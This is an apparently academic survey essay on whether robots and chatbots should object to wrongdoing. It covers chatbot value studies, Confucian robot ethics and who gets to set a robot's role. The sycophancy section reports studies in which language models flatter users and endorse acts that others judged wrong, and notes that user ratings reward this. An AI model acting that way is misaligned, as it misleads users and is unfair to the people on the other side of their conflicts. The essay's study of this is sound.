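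One participant in the 2026 study wrote that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had asked inappropriate questions before, and a politer one if this was the first time. This could be fairer to first offenders, but the robot would have to keep a record of everyone's misconduct. About 20 of the 200 participants raised concerns about what data the robot collected and who would see it, including whether it would report people to a supervisor. People who know that the robot keeps such a record may experience even a gentle rebuke as a threat.

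Researchers can estimate the severity *s* by asking people how wrong an act is, but the estimate is least reliable for minor requests, because people disagree more about them. In the 2026 study, participants rated the pay code 6.5 out of 7 for wrongness, with a standard deviation of 0.9, while the prank averaged 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Jackson and colleagues had similar trouble with the hint, because opinions in earlier tests ranged almost evenly from impermissible to permissible. Minor requests are also the ones for which people most clearly dislike a harsh reply, so a cautious designer would have the robot answer them gently, or simply give the student a hint.

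## What chatbots in use show

Chatbot developers already have to choose whether their chatbots should object, reply gently or simply help, and they face this choice in far more conversations than any robot has held. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that users send OpenAI's ChatGPT alone about a billion messages a day. Many of these users want something for themselves, whereas most participants in the robot studies watched or imagined someone else making a request.

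Findings about chatbots may not hold for a robot that speaks aloud in a shared room. A chatbot usually writes to one person in private, so no bystander learns from its reply what a group accepts. Chatbot users also mostly want text or advice, while someone may order a robot to hit a colleague.

### How often a chatbot takes a moral position

In Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models label the values that each side expressed and how Claude responded to the user's values.

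| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing (accepting the concern but suggesting another way to see it) | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance, including refusals | 3.0% |
| No values to respond to | 35.7% |

Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4% of these conversations. Among those with any values to respond to, it resisted them in about 8% and supported them in about two thirds.

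Most of this support was probably not moral approval. Huang and colleagues count any consideration about what is good or desirable as a value, including clarity and efficiency. The value users expressed most often was authenticity, which came up most in conversations about marketing, fiction and job applications. Helping a man make his cover letter sound like him therefore counts as supporting his values.

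Claude mostly showed strong resistance when users wanted something that Anthropic's rules probably forbid, such as hacking techniques. Reframing was more typical of conversations about relationships and mental health, where many everyday moral questions come up. In those conversations, Claude seems to have redirected people more often than it opposed them.

Huang and colleagues also analyzed separately the values Claude had stated outright. Ethical principles such as preventing harm were prominent among these, and Claude stated them more often when it resisted or reframed. So users mostly read about a chatbot's moral principles when it disagrees with them, and have to infer its approval from its help. If a tenant asks for a convincing excuse for late rent and the chatbot writes one without comment, it implies that lying to a landlord is acceptable, much as the robot implied that punching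 someone was acceptable when it asked which Sean to punch. The study can't show how often this happens, because its categories don't separate support for a bad plan from support for a good one.

The labels are also uncertain. Human reviewers judged 98.8% of the extracted values to be accurate, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own replies. One analysis found user values in 45% of conversations, while the analysis in the table found them in 64%. The first counted only values that users stated explicitly, which may explain the gap. Anthropic has since replaced these models, and the study did not measure how the replies affected users.

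### Early experiments on moral advice

Experiments on that question began soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but still influenced people's moral judgements. People were influenced even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much. The researchers concluded that telling users they are dealing with a machine is not enough to protect them. This underestimation is also a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether a machine has changed their minds.

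Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reported two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, though it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions.

Krügel and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" its users' moral judgement. That may be true for an individual who acts on arbitrary advice. But if a chatbot tells one user that an act is wrong and another that it is fine, the effects on a society's norms should partly cancel out. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the more worrying possibility that the answers lean one way, in which case widespread use could shift a society's morality in that direction.

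### Assistants that take the user's side

There is evidence of a lean, though it is towards whoever is typing rather than towards any particular norm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 language models three sets of messages and measured how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done:

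- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' average rate was 47% above the human rate of 39%. The difference appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 86%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the average rate was 51%. The forum's users had voted that every one of these people was in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the average rate was 47%.

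The Reddit figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the forum had condemned, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design, and a model that judged by coin toss would have sided with the poster 50% of the time. The same models' verdicts on people whom the forum had excused would be a useful comparison. The result for general advice is better evidence that the models favour the user, because people's answers to those requests varied.

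The rates also leave out replies that took no explicit position. For the harmful acts, the typical model took an explicit position in only about 1,430 cases, so it openly endorsed roughly one act in ten. But Cheng and colleagues point out that a reply can endorse an act without saying so. If someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the chatbot offers only suggestions, it has implicitly accepted X. Lewis's rule of accommodation gives the same result. Cheng and colleagues also counted implicit endorsements and report that the models still looked sycophantic.

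Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to test how sycophancy affects people in a conflict. In the first, 804 participants read about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged one person to be wrong. They imagined being that person and read a chatbot's reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to endorse them less often.

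Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average ratings differed from the other group's.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 higher (62%) | 1.04 higher (25%) |
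| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 lower (28%) | 0.49 lower (10%) |

The smaller effects in the second experiment are probably more realistic, since people who have lived through a quarrel already have an opinion about it. The reduction in willingness to make amends could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75 points.

Neither comparison shows what people would have thought without a chatbot, and the experiment with the cash box had the same gap. The sycophantic replies may have made people more stubborn, or the other replies, which in the first experiment sided with Reddit against the user, may have made them more willing to apologise. If a machine's criticism did have that effect, it would support the duty to speak up better than anything from the experiments on cheating. However, participants only said what they intended to do, and people who say they will apologise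 don't always do it.

In the second experiment, nobody checked who had been at fault. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that told them so would not have misled them.

We also can't conclude that these people had changed their norms. A man who decides he needn't apologise for missing his sister's wedding may still think people owe apologies when they let someone down. He has changed his view of whether the norm applies to him, which can damage a relationship as much as giving up the norm. His sister may be getting similar reassurance from her own chatbot, so each could become surer that the other should apologise first.

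In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often than the non-sycophantic ones did, which suggests how sycophancy might work. A chatbot could therefore encourage people to make amends without criticising them, by asking how the other person felt.

In both experiments, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Developers use people's ratings to train their models, so these preferences give them a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic.

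This appears to conflict with the robot studies, where people preferred a clear refusal over a vague one and wanted to hear the moral reason. But most of those participants were judging a reply to somebody else, and even those who played Riley did not really want Sam's pay code. People may dislike a machine that objects to their own requests even if they like one that objects to other people's. If so, studies of onlookers overestimate how well people accept a robot's objections to their own requests.

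It is uncertain how far sycophancy from a robot would have the same effects. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the chatbot's wording was human-like or machine-like, and they report that their findings held either way. That is some reason to expect a similar result from a robot that gives private advice, but adding a body and a voice is a much bigger change than altering the wording. In a team, the other colleague in the quarrel might also be in the room and could respond.

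### Norm leakage

Cheng and colleagues asked people about a quarrel they had discussed with the chatbot. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that chatbots could also affect how users treat people they have never mentioned to one. In what they call *norm leakage*, communication habits from conversations with AI carry over into how users talk to other people and judge them. Chatbots answer at once, take no offence and respond to "shorten this" as readily as to a polite request, so users get a lot of practice at giving curt orders to something articulate. Gu and colleagues suspect that some users will come to expect the same compliance from people and be frustrated when a colleague objects or asks for a reason.

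Their main experimental evidence comes from work by Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger, Zhang and colleagues, and Kim and McGill.

| Experiment | The machine | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tey and colleagues (1,261 people) | A GPT-4 chatbot, introduced either as an AI or as a person called Alex | People who thought it was an AI judged an unrelated person's work more harshly |
| Harrell and Traeger (4,171 people) | Bots that defected in an economic game | People cooperated less with other people |
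| Zhang and colleagues | An AI that treated people unfairly | People were less willing to punish unrelated human wrongdoers |
| Kim and McGill | Artificial agents with social and emotional abilities | Real people seemed less human, and mistreating them seemed more tolerable |

These results make it plausible that dealing with machines affects how people treat one another shortly afterwards. They give much less support to the idea that compliant machines teach people bad manners, because the bots in the second experiment and the AI in the third treated people badly. Gu and colleagues worry about chatbots that do the opposite.

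The experiment by Tey and colleagues comes closest, because people who thought they were dealing with an AI also wrote to it in more demanding language. But both groups used the same model, so the experiment cannot show that a compliant machine has a worse effect than one that sometimes resists. The difference in harshness might also have arisen because chatting with "Alex" put people in a generous mood, and it was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.24). If the scores were bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person from the AI group would have judged more harshly than one from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

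Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments measured short-term effects, and that nobody knows how long these last or how large they are outside the laboratory. In a four-week study they cite, people who used a chatbot more also reported socialising less, but the study had no group without AI, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. They also note that messaging apps were encouraging people to be brief before chatbots became popular, and that some people may even learn patience from a chatbot that is always patient with them. They leave open whether, and for whom, the expectations that sycophantic chatbots create extend to human relationships.

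Even if habits carry over, "norm leakage" may not be the best name for the effect. Someone who has become curt from giving orders to a chatbot has acquired a habit in Bicchieri's sense, since she would keep it whatever others expected. The norm of politeness in her office would change only if her colleagues noticed and began to expect less politeness from one another.

The proposal predicts that robots should have a stronger effect than chatbots. According to Gu and colleagues, behaviour carries over more easily between situations that people perceive as similar. Ordering a robot to fetch a tool, aloud and in front of colleagues, is more like asking a person than typing to a chatbot is. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues suggest that designers consider voices and interfaces that are clearly not human. They also want AI systems to answer demeaning messages with calm firmness instead of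 silent compliance, and to point out when a request is uncivil.

### What developers tell their chatbots about preaching

Developers have mostly instructed their models to moralize less. The first version of the Model Spec, the rules OpenAI published for its models in 2024, left little room for moral speech. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks how to get away with shoplifting. The ideal response is "I can't help with that", with no mention of stealing being wrong. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, the defaults also included encouraging fairness and kindness and not trying to change anyone's mind, which can conflict.

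Later versions also emphasised users' own judgement. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that, under the February 2025 version, models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) says it makes as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that OpenAI also expected models to take clear positions on some issues, such as disinformation.

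OpenAI has since explained, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), why it does not want its models to enforce its idea of the social good. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. OpenAI argues that if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

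Anthropic's rules put more weight on character but discourage sermons just as strongly. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful and flattery as corrosive. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a post that lightly adapts the text, lists faults to avoid, including lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, assuming bad intent without need and adding excessive warnings.

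Anthropic allows Claude to disagree. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should then do as the user wishes. It may also refuse to help with something it judges unethical, as a "conscientious objector", even if Anthropic asks. The company prefers judgement to fixed rules partly because it believes training a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on a model's character. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help learns to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model might similarly become sanctimonious if it were trained to object to every wrong, or indifferent if it were trained never to object.

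Developers' written rules are only a rough guide to how their chatbots behave. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules. The main scores for each model came from a model by the same developer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on the rules against judgemental refusals. In OpenAI's own later tests, compliance with the whole Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall figures do not show how often the newer models moralise.

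### Whether "don't preach" conflicts with "speak up"

The rules against preaching are compatible with the first of the two duties from the robotics literature, which is to avoid condoning wrongdoing by accident. Anthropic's warnings about sycophancy support that duty. The rules also allow criticism that a user has asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot whether he treated his sister badly wants a moral judgement, and the chatbot can answer "yes, I think you did" without preaching.

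They fit less well with the duty to object when nobody has asked. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. Riley's plan to take Sam's pay code falls outside that right, so Claude could object without being paternalistic. A family quarrel is harder to classify because it belongs to the user's own life but also affects someone whose side the chatbot hasn't heard. The chatbot could easily be unfair to the user if it rebukes them confidently, but helping without question could be unfair to the sister.

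Even when both sides agree that the machine should refuse, they may disagree about the wording. In the study of the NAO and the sleeping Gabbie, people mostly wanted the robot to give a moral reason. The ideal response in OpenAI's 2024 example does not include one. But the study's participants were onlookers, and a person who has just asked for shoplifting tips may well prefer a short refusal to a reason they already know. In the dice experiments, moreover, one sentence from a robot about cheating did not deter anyone.

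The case for explaining a refusal is stronger when other people are listening. If a teenager at home asks a chatbot how to shoplift and it replies "I can't help with that", she doesn't get the tips, and nobody else hears the reply. If a robot gives her the same reply in front of her friends, they have to guess whether it objects to stealing or just doesn't know much about it.

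## Whether robots should take part, and whose norms they would speak for

If the robot told the teenager that shoplifting is wrong, her friends would not have to guess. Several researchers in human-robot interaction think designers have a duty to build robots that do this. Their argument depends on claims about people, some better tested than others, and assumes that somebody has decided which acts the robot should call wrong.

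### The argument and its evidence

Researchers have made the argument in pieces, across several papers. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. People treat robots that speak as moral agents (empirical).
2. Such robots influence the norms of the people around them, whether or not anyone intends it (empirical).
3. A robot that stays silent when someone proposes a wrong can seem to condone it (empirical).
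4. Designers ought to prevent their robots from weakening norms worth keeping (moral).
5. So designers must make robots object to wrongs (conclusion).

There is good evidence that people blame machines. Earlier studies had found this, and Kneer and Stuart (2021) tried to explain it in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. They suspected that people attribute to AI systems the kind of guilty mind that matters in criminal law. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people who thought it made sense to blame a machine blamed an AI system as much as they blamed the humans involved. Others saw the system as a subordinate of its developers and users, and blamed it moderately.

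Robots that give moral advice may get more blame than human advisers. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants judged advisers who had recommended either acting or doing nothing, and they blamed robots more overall (Bayes factor 122.4). For advice to do nothing, the average blame was 5.3 for a robot and 3.4 for a human. For advice to act, the averages were 4.2 and 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

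In all these studies, though, people blamed a machine, while the argument depends on people hearing a machine's words as a moral position. A driver can blame her satnav for sending her the wrong way without caring whether it approves of her driving. The experiments with Pepper come closer to showing this, because participants inferred from its question what it considered permissible. But the experiments don't show that anyone regarded Pepper as a member of the group whose approval mattered.

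One laboratory has found that a robot's question can make a wrong seem more permissible, but attempts to strengthen norms have mostly failed or given unclear results. There is better evidence that machines can influence people without anyone intending it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted speech after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief conversation with a chatbot also led participants to adopt its words. OpenAI presumably did not intend to spread these words. But following a norm often requires people to forgo something they want, which picking up a word does not.

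The claim about silence is the least tested. In *Voice in the Machine*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) suggest that people may read a robot's silence about a sexist remark as a sign that the remark wasn't serious, or even as approval. Lewis's rule of accommodation predicts much the same, but none of the experiments on norm weakening included a robot that said nothing. Bystanders might also assume that a silent robot had not heard the remark or could not understand it, which they would be slower to assume about a colleague.

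Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A robot can avoid condoning a wrong without calling anything wrong, either by refusing to help or by avoiding the subject. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues recommend that designers restrict robots to topics on which they can guarantee responsible communication, and say that a robot may sometimes need to profess ignorance. They add that not every robot needs to make small talk. A robot vacuum cleaner that understands only "start", "stop" and "go home", for example, is unlikely to weaken its users' moral norms.

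Anyone arguing that robots must object has to show that an objection does some good that a plain refusal doesn't. Zhu and colleagues look for that good in Confucian ethics.

### A friend who remonstrates

Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on Confucius, Mencius and other thinkers from before 221 BCE, and on the seventeenth-century scholar Wang Fuzhi. They read Confucian ethics as an ethics of roles. What someone ought to do depends on whether she is a daughter, a teacher or a friend, and on what that role requires of her towards a particular person. On this view, living in these relationships is what makes someone a person.

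People also become good through their relationships. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, give the example of a father who learns the virtues of fatherhood from dealing with his daughter rather than from books. They describe moral development as observing how others behave, reflecting on it and practising. If this is right, anyone a person spends a lot of time with can help or hinder her development, and that could include a robot.

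Designers build a social robot for some role, such as tutor, carer or teammate, so a Confucian can ask what it would mean to fill that role well. Both papers use three principles that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed in 2017:

1. A robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not act in ways that cause people the greatest displeasure when it has other options.
3. It must help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this conflicts with the first two principles. It must also refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's evil qualities or produce immorality.

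Classical Confucians described five model relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues take friendship as the model for robots that people live or work with for a long time. In the Confucian view, a woman who sees her friend about to do wrong and keeps quiet to please him fails him, because she misses a chance to help him become better. She should remonstrate with him, even if it is impolite. Politeness normally makes conversation easier, but it should not defeat the purpose of the relationship. Confucius distrusted "a clever tongue and fine appearance", and Zhu and colleagues reject the popular idea that Confucians care only about harmony.

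Zhu and colleagues expect a rebuke to develop reciprocity (*shu*) and the "heart of shame" in the person who hears it. Reciprocity is the virtue of not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. After a rebuke, a man who told a robot to humiliate a colleague might imagine being humiliated himself. Mencius counted the heart of shame among four innate tendencies, and it can grow into righteousness. A rebuke may make the man blush or sweat, and they think such bodily reactions help him learn. If the rebukes work, he should eventually blame himself before the robot says anything, and the robot would need to rebuke him less often.

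Confucian thinkers also set conditions on when to rebuke someone. Wang Fuzhi thought that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows at once, and the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, advises against censuring what is already past. A robot can follow this advice because it often hears a request before anyone has acted on it. A friend should also blame someone only if she expects the blame to make him reflect, so a robot would need some grasp of what the person thinks and feels. It would owe less to strangers than to its teammates, because Confucian care is strongest in close relationships.

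The worry about the moral ecosystem is largely about bystanders, but a Confucian friend rebukes someone for that person's own sake. On this account, the friend has no reason to speak if the person can't be persuaded, even though that may be when bystanders most need to hear an objection.

Friendship is also an awkward model for a machine that takes orders. Zhu and colleagues concede that a son's rebuke of his father may not work because of the difference in power, but they say that robots rarely play the son's role. But a workplace robot may resemble a ruler's minister more than a friend. The 2019 paper quotes Confucius's advice not to accept as a friend "one who is not your equal", and suggests that people should look for robots that can make them better. A robot's moral quality, however, depends on what its designers gave it. A human friend who is wrong can learn from being told so, but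 a robot's teammate may have to ask the manufacturer to correct it.

The evidence that Zhu and colleagues cite does not clearly favour harshness either. In a 2015 study by Jung and colleagues, a robot responded to rudeness between teammates with lines such as "Dude, what the heck! Let's stay positive." These lines made the team more aware of the rudeness and helped it deal with conflict, but they were closer to jokes than rebukes. Kronrod and colleagues found in 2012 that blunt appeals persuade people who already think an issue is important, while polite ones work better on people who don't. A harsh rebuke may therefore work best on people who already take the norm seriously, and so have the least need of it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that robotics researchers have hardly studied how politeness changes a robot's influence on norms.

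### Judging the role instead of the robot

In *Shifting Perspectives*, a commentary on their paper, the philosopher David Gunkel (2020) points out that most work on robot ethics begins by asking whether a robot has consciousness, feelings or some other property that would make it a moral agent. Zhu and colleagues ask instead what the robot contributes to the people around it. Gunkel thinks this is the better question, because a machine can persuade people whether or not it has any of those properties.

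Gunkel sees a resemblance between Confucian ethics and the "relational turn", an approach that he and Mark Coeckelbergh developed independently. It holds that moral standing depends on a being's relationships with others rather than its inner properties. John Danaher has criticised the approach for giving little guidance on how to behave. Gunkel believes Confucian ethics can help, since it attaches duties to roles. But he warns against treating it as another version of the relational turn, because that would reduce a different tradition to something Western readers already know.

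Gunkel ends with a rebuke of his own, in the spirit of Confucian friendship. Zhu and colleagues had written that robots might acquire transferable "moral knowledge" through long-term interaction with teammates, and that computer scientists call this "deep learning". But the term refers to neural networks with many layers. According to Gunkel, such a network acquires weighted connections that turn inputs into suitable outputs, and calling this knowledge goes too far. He adds that moral knowledge a robot could carry from one setting to another sounds like the general principles that role ethics was meant to replace.

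In practice, if a robot can't carry over what it has learned, somebody has to tell it what each role requires in each new team. The generator that Wen, Han and Williams built for role-based replies already needs this information. A robot that works from a list of what good teachers do is following rules about roles, and whoever writes the list decides what a good teacher is.

Gunkel's change of question makes it easier to accept that robots influence people, because a robot only has to occupy a role to have influence. But changing the question does not show who should be held responsible for that influence.

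### Shame and the robot that does not judge

Zhu and colleagues expect rebukes to work through shame. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, the philosopher Alexis Elder examines whether they would. Elder explains that many European and American writers regard shame as harmful because it makes people devalue themselves and become defensive. Confucians value shame, but only when people are ashamed of the right things. According to the *Analects*, people should be ashamed of failing to live up to their words, but not of wearing poor clothes or asking questions of their social inferiors.

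Elder's difficulty is that robots often seem to teach well because people do not feel judged by them. When students believed that software had commented on their essay drafts, they rewrote more and were less resentful than after comments from a teacher. Language learners with a robot tutor made more mistakes early on and improved significantly later, perhaps because they were less afraid of embarrassing themselves. For a similar reason, some older people prefer a robot's help with washing or using the toilet.

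Elder thinks it is ad hoc to reply that shame hinders language learners but helps moral learners. Elder takes more seriously the possibility that the students distrusted their teachers, and that criticism would have worked in a better relationship, but prefers a different explanation, in which a robot is like a cartoon of a person. It presents the outline of a role, with too little detail for anyone to read spite into its words. In mature Confucian shame, people measure themselves against an imagined ideal observer, not against every actual critic. A simple robot might stand in for that observer better than an irritable colleague. It might also give people a playful "as-if" space, a phrase Elder takes from Michael Puett, where they can try out a norm without the usual quarrels.

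The evidence for this attractive idea is thin. The finding about essays comes from a news report and concerns how much students rewrote, not how well. The students also treated the software's comments as a game to win. They seem to have been pursuing points instead of the original goal, which Elder calls gamification and distinguishes from an "as-if" space. Criticism of a badly organised paragraph also differs from moral criticism because it does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

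Elder also credits Zhu and colleagues with finding that even vehement rebukes make a robot more likeable if they suit the offence. Their 2020 paper surveys earlier experiments and reports no new one. The relevant experiment is the Battleship study, which provides little evidence about shame. Its clearest result was that people dislike a robot that scolds someone over something small.

If Elder is right, Zhu and colleagues face a dilemma. A robot that seems to pass judgement may make people defensive, which makes rebukes fail. If the robot doesn't seem to judge, it avoids this problem, but people have less reason to take its words as a sign of what the group thinks.

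Elder suggests that researchers could give the same rebuke through a person, a lifelike robot and a simple robot, and record both whether people blush and what they do later. They could vary how long participants have known the robot, and whether it is a teacher or a colleague. They could also check whether people who get used to a robot's rebukes respond better to rebukes from other people. That last test would matter most for the moral ecosystem, since most of its members are human.

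### Standing without accountability

People who accept that a rebuke is accurate may still ask what entitles the speaker to give it. When they deny a human critic this standing, they usually cite hypocrisy, complicity or meddling. A robot has never been tempted to cheat in an exam, so it can hardly be a hypocrite about cheating, but its owner can be. If a warehouse robot rebukes a packer for adding ten minutes to her timesheet, she may point out that the company that owns it has owed her overtime since March.

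A more basic objection is that people who blame others expect to take blame in return. If Mr Knightley had been cruel to Miss Bates the following week, Emma could have reproached him, and he would have minded. Nobody can reproach a robot in the same way, so it may lack the standing to blame anyone.

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin replies that people overestimate what responsibility requires. Gogoshin follows Strawson in starting from how people actually praise and blame. They can't see one another's reasons, so in practice they check whether someone behaves as the norms require. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would pass this test, and a stricter test would exclude many human beings. Gogoshin does not claim that anyone can build such a robot yet, or that it would be good to admit one to the moral community.

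But on Gogoshin's own account, blame works on people because disapproval is unpleasant and approval is pleasant. If a robot feels neither, blaming it when it goes wrong may have no effect, and someone will have to repair or reprogram it. Treating the robot this way is what Strawson calls taking the objective attitude, which is hard to reconcile with counting it as a member of a moral community.

Engineers might be able to make robots respond to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful robots would need this ability, because they would have to learn how to behave in unfamiliar situations partly from others' criticism, as people do. Altehenger and Menges conclude in *The point of blaming AI systems* that blaming AI can serve important functions that blaming humans serves. This gives people a good reason to blame AI, though other reasons could outweigh it.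 *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues instead that blaming robots is irrational and morally wrong in itself.

If Altehenger and Menges are right, a robot that changes its behaviour after criticism is easier to correct, which removes one objection to letting it criticise others. But the robot still risks nothing when it speaks, so this will not satisfy people who think that standing to criticise requires such a risk.

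Another worry is that people who blame a robot will blame its makers less. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people who blamed AI systems also blamed the developers more. But Kneer and Stuart found signs that as a system becomes more sophisticated, more blame shifts from its human user to the system. If both results are true, a supervisor who lets a sophisticated robot deliver his rebukes might escape blame for an unfair one, while the manufacturer would not.

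A better reply to the problem of standing may be that robots can object without blaming. A robot that says "I won't give you the code, because Sam could lose his pay" is refusing the request and stating a fact. It needs no more standing for this than a warning label on a poisonous cleaning fluid does. Blaming someone, as in "You should be ashamed of yourself," does require standing. The formal reply that people preferred in the experiments with Riley falls in between, because "on this team, we don't ask such things" implies that the robot belongs to the team. Designers who limit robots to giving reasons would avoid most of the problem of standing, but they would give up the blame-laden rebukes that Zhu and colleagues wanted.

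### Words that cost the speaker nothing

Deb Roy, who directs MIT's Center for Constructive Communication, raises a related concern about machine speech in general in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in *The Atlantic* (Roy, 2026). He asks what it means to have speech without a speaker. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he argues that legal penalties, social sanctions and damage to reputation can restrain speech only if there is "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" by it. He thinks large language models provide no such agent.

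In moral language, the concern is that rebukes could lose their value. A nurse who tells a colleague that he was rough with a patient risks an argument and perhaps a friendship, so he can infer that she thinks the matter is serious. A robot can say the same sentence forty times a day at no risk. From that, he can infer that somebody once wrote a rule about rough handling, but not that anyone on the ward cares enough to speak up. If he gets used to ignoring the robot, he might also pay less attention to the nurse.

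Nobody appears to have tested this last step, and it could easily be wrong. People have lived with printed notices and recorded announcements and still listen to one another. But they do tune out announcements, and a robot that talks like a colleague is more like the nurse than a notice is. Researchers could place robots that object often in some teams and robots that rarely object in others, then compare how people react when a human teammate complains.

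Roy's own remedy, given in an interview with Dizikes (*Q&A*, 2026), is that a person should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, even if AI helped to write it. His centre uses AI to find themes in group discussions, but participants can check and override the results at each key step.

A similar arrangement for robots would also help with standing. The hospital could display the name of the senior nurse who approved the robot's rules, and staff could complain to her. When the robot objected to rough handling, it would be passing on her judgement, and she would have something to lose if the rules were foolish. This works best for a short list of rules, because if a language model composes each rebuke, she is answerable for sentences she has never seen.

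### Obeying instead of reflecting

People might also trust a robot too much, whereas the objections so far suppose that they will resent or ignore it. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues expect people to listen to talking robots even on subjects where the robots have no real competence, because a body encourages trust and language suggests intelligence. They distinguish trust in a robot's abilities from ethical trust, and think talking robots will attract both. A worker who has seen a robot find the right spare part every day for a year may start to believe what it says about fairness too.

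How bad deference is depends on what the robot is for. If the aim is only to maintain a norm, such as not cheating, deference matters little, because people who obey the robot still follow the norm. For Zhu and colleagues it is a failure, because they want people to examine themselves, and someone who waits for the robot's verdict has stopped doing so.

The cadets who changed their answers twice in quick succession partly support this worry. But human assistants swayed cadets about as often as robots did, so the problem may lie in advice generally. The studies of cheating suggest a different danger, since participants who credited the robot with more moral capacity cheated more, and a remark that leads some people to obey could lead others to defy it.

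Zhu and colleagues hoped that role-based language would make people reflect more, but the later counting study did not support this. It may be more effective to ask people a question, such as how Sam would manage without his pay, and then give them time to think. The robot could still refuse to hand over the code in the meantime.

### Who assigns the role

Liu's first principle is that a robot should fulfil its assigned role, but it does not specify who may assign that role. In most workplaces that will be the employer. A company could have its robots say that a good team member doesn't leave before the work is finished, or that loyal colleagues settle their complaints privately. Both statements have the same form as "a good classmate would not help with cheating". The company would be using moral language, through the robot, to get compliance it would otherwise have to pay for or negotiate.

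The experiments on strengthening norms already had a mild version of this problem. The robot that asked crowdworkers for high-quality data reminded them of a duty to the people paying them, though they probably accepted that duty. Nobody built a robot to remind the researchers to pay fair rates, and companies that buy robots are unlikely to ask for one.

Governments could use robots in the same way, with fewer limits. A robot in a station could tell passengers that good citizens report people who criticise officials. Even if nobody believed it, passengers might suppose that others did, and stop speaking freely to one another. Such a norm could last for the same reason as the norm of veiling in Bicchieri's example. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues note that talking robots can also record the conversations around them and pass on what they hear. A robot that did this would make it even riskier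 for people to find out that their neighbours disagree with the norm.

Human supervisors and officials have long preached to people under them, but robots can all say the same thing. If forty foremen receive a bad instruction, some will ignore it, soften it or warn the workers, whereas forty robots with the same software will repeat it exactly. People who hear the robots may take what they say as the view of forty members of the group, although it reflects one decision. Yakura and colleagues raise a similar concern about chatbots, which could give a few large providers a hidden influence on culture. They measured the spread of words, and it is still an open question whether moral views spread in the same way.

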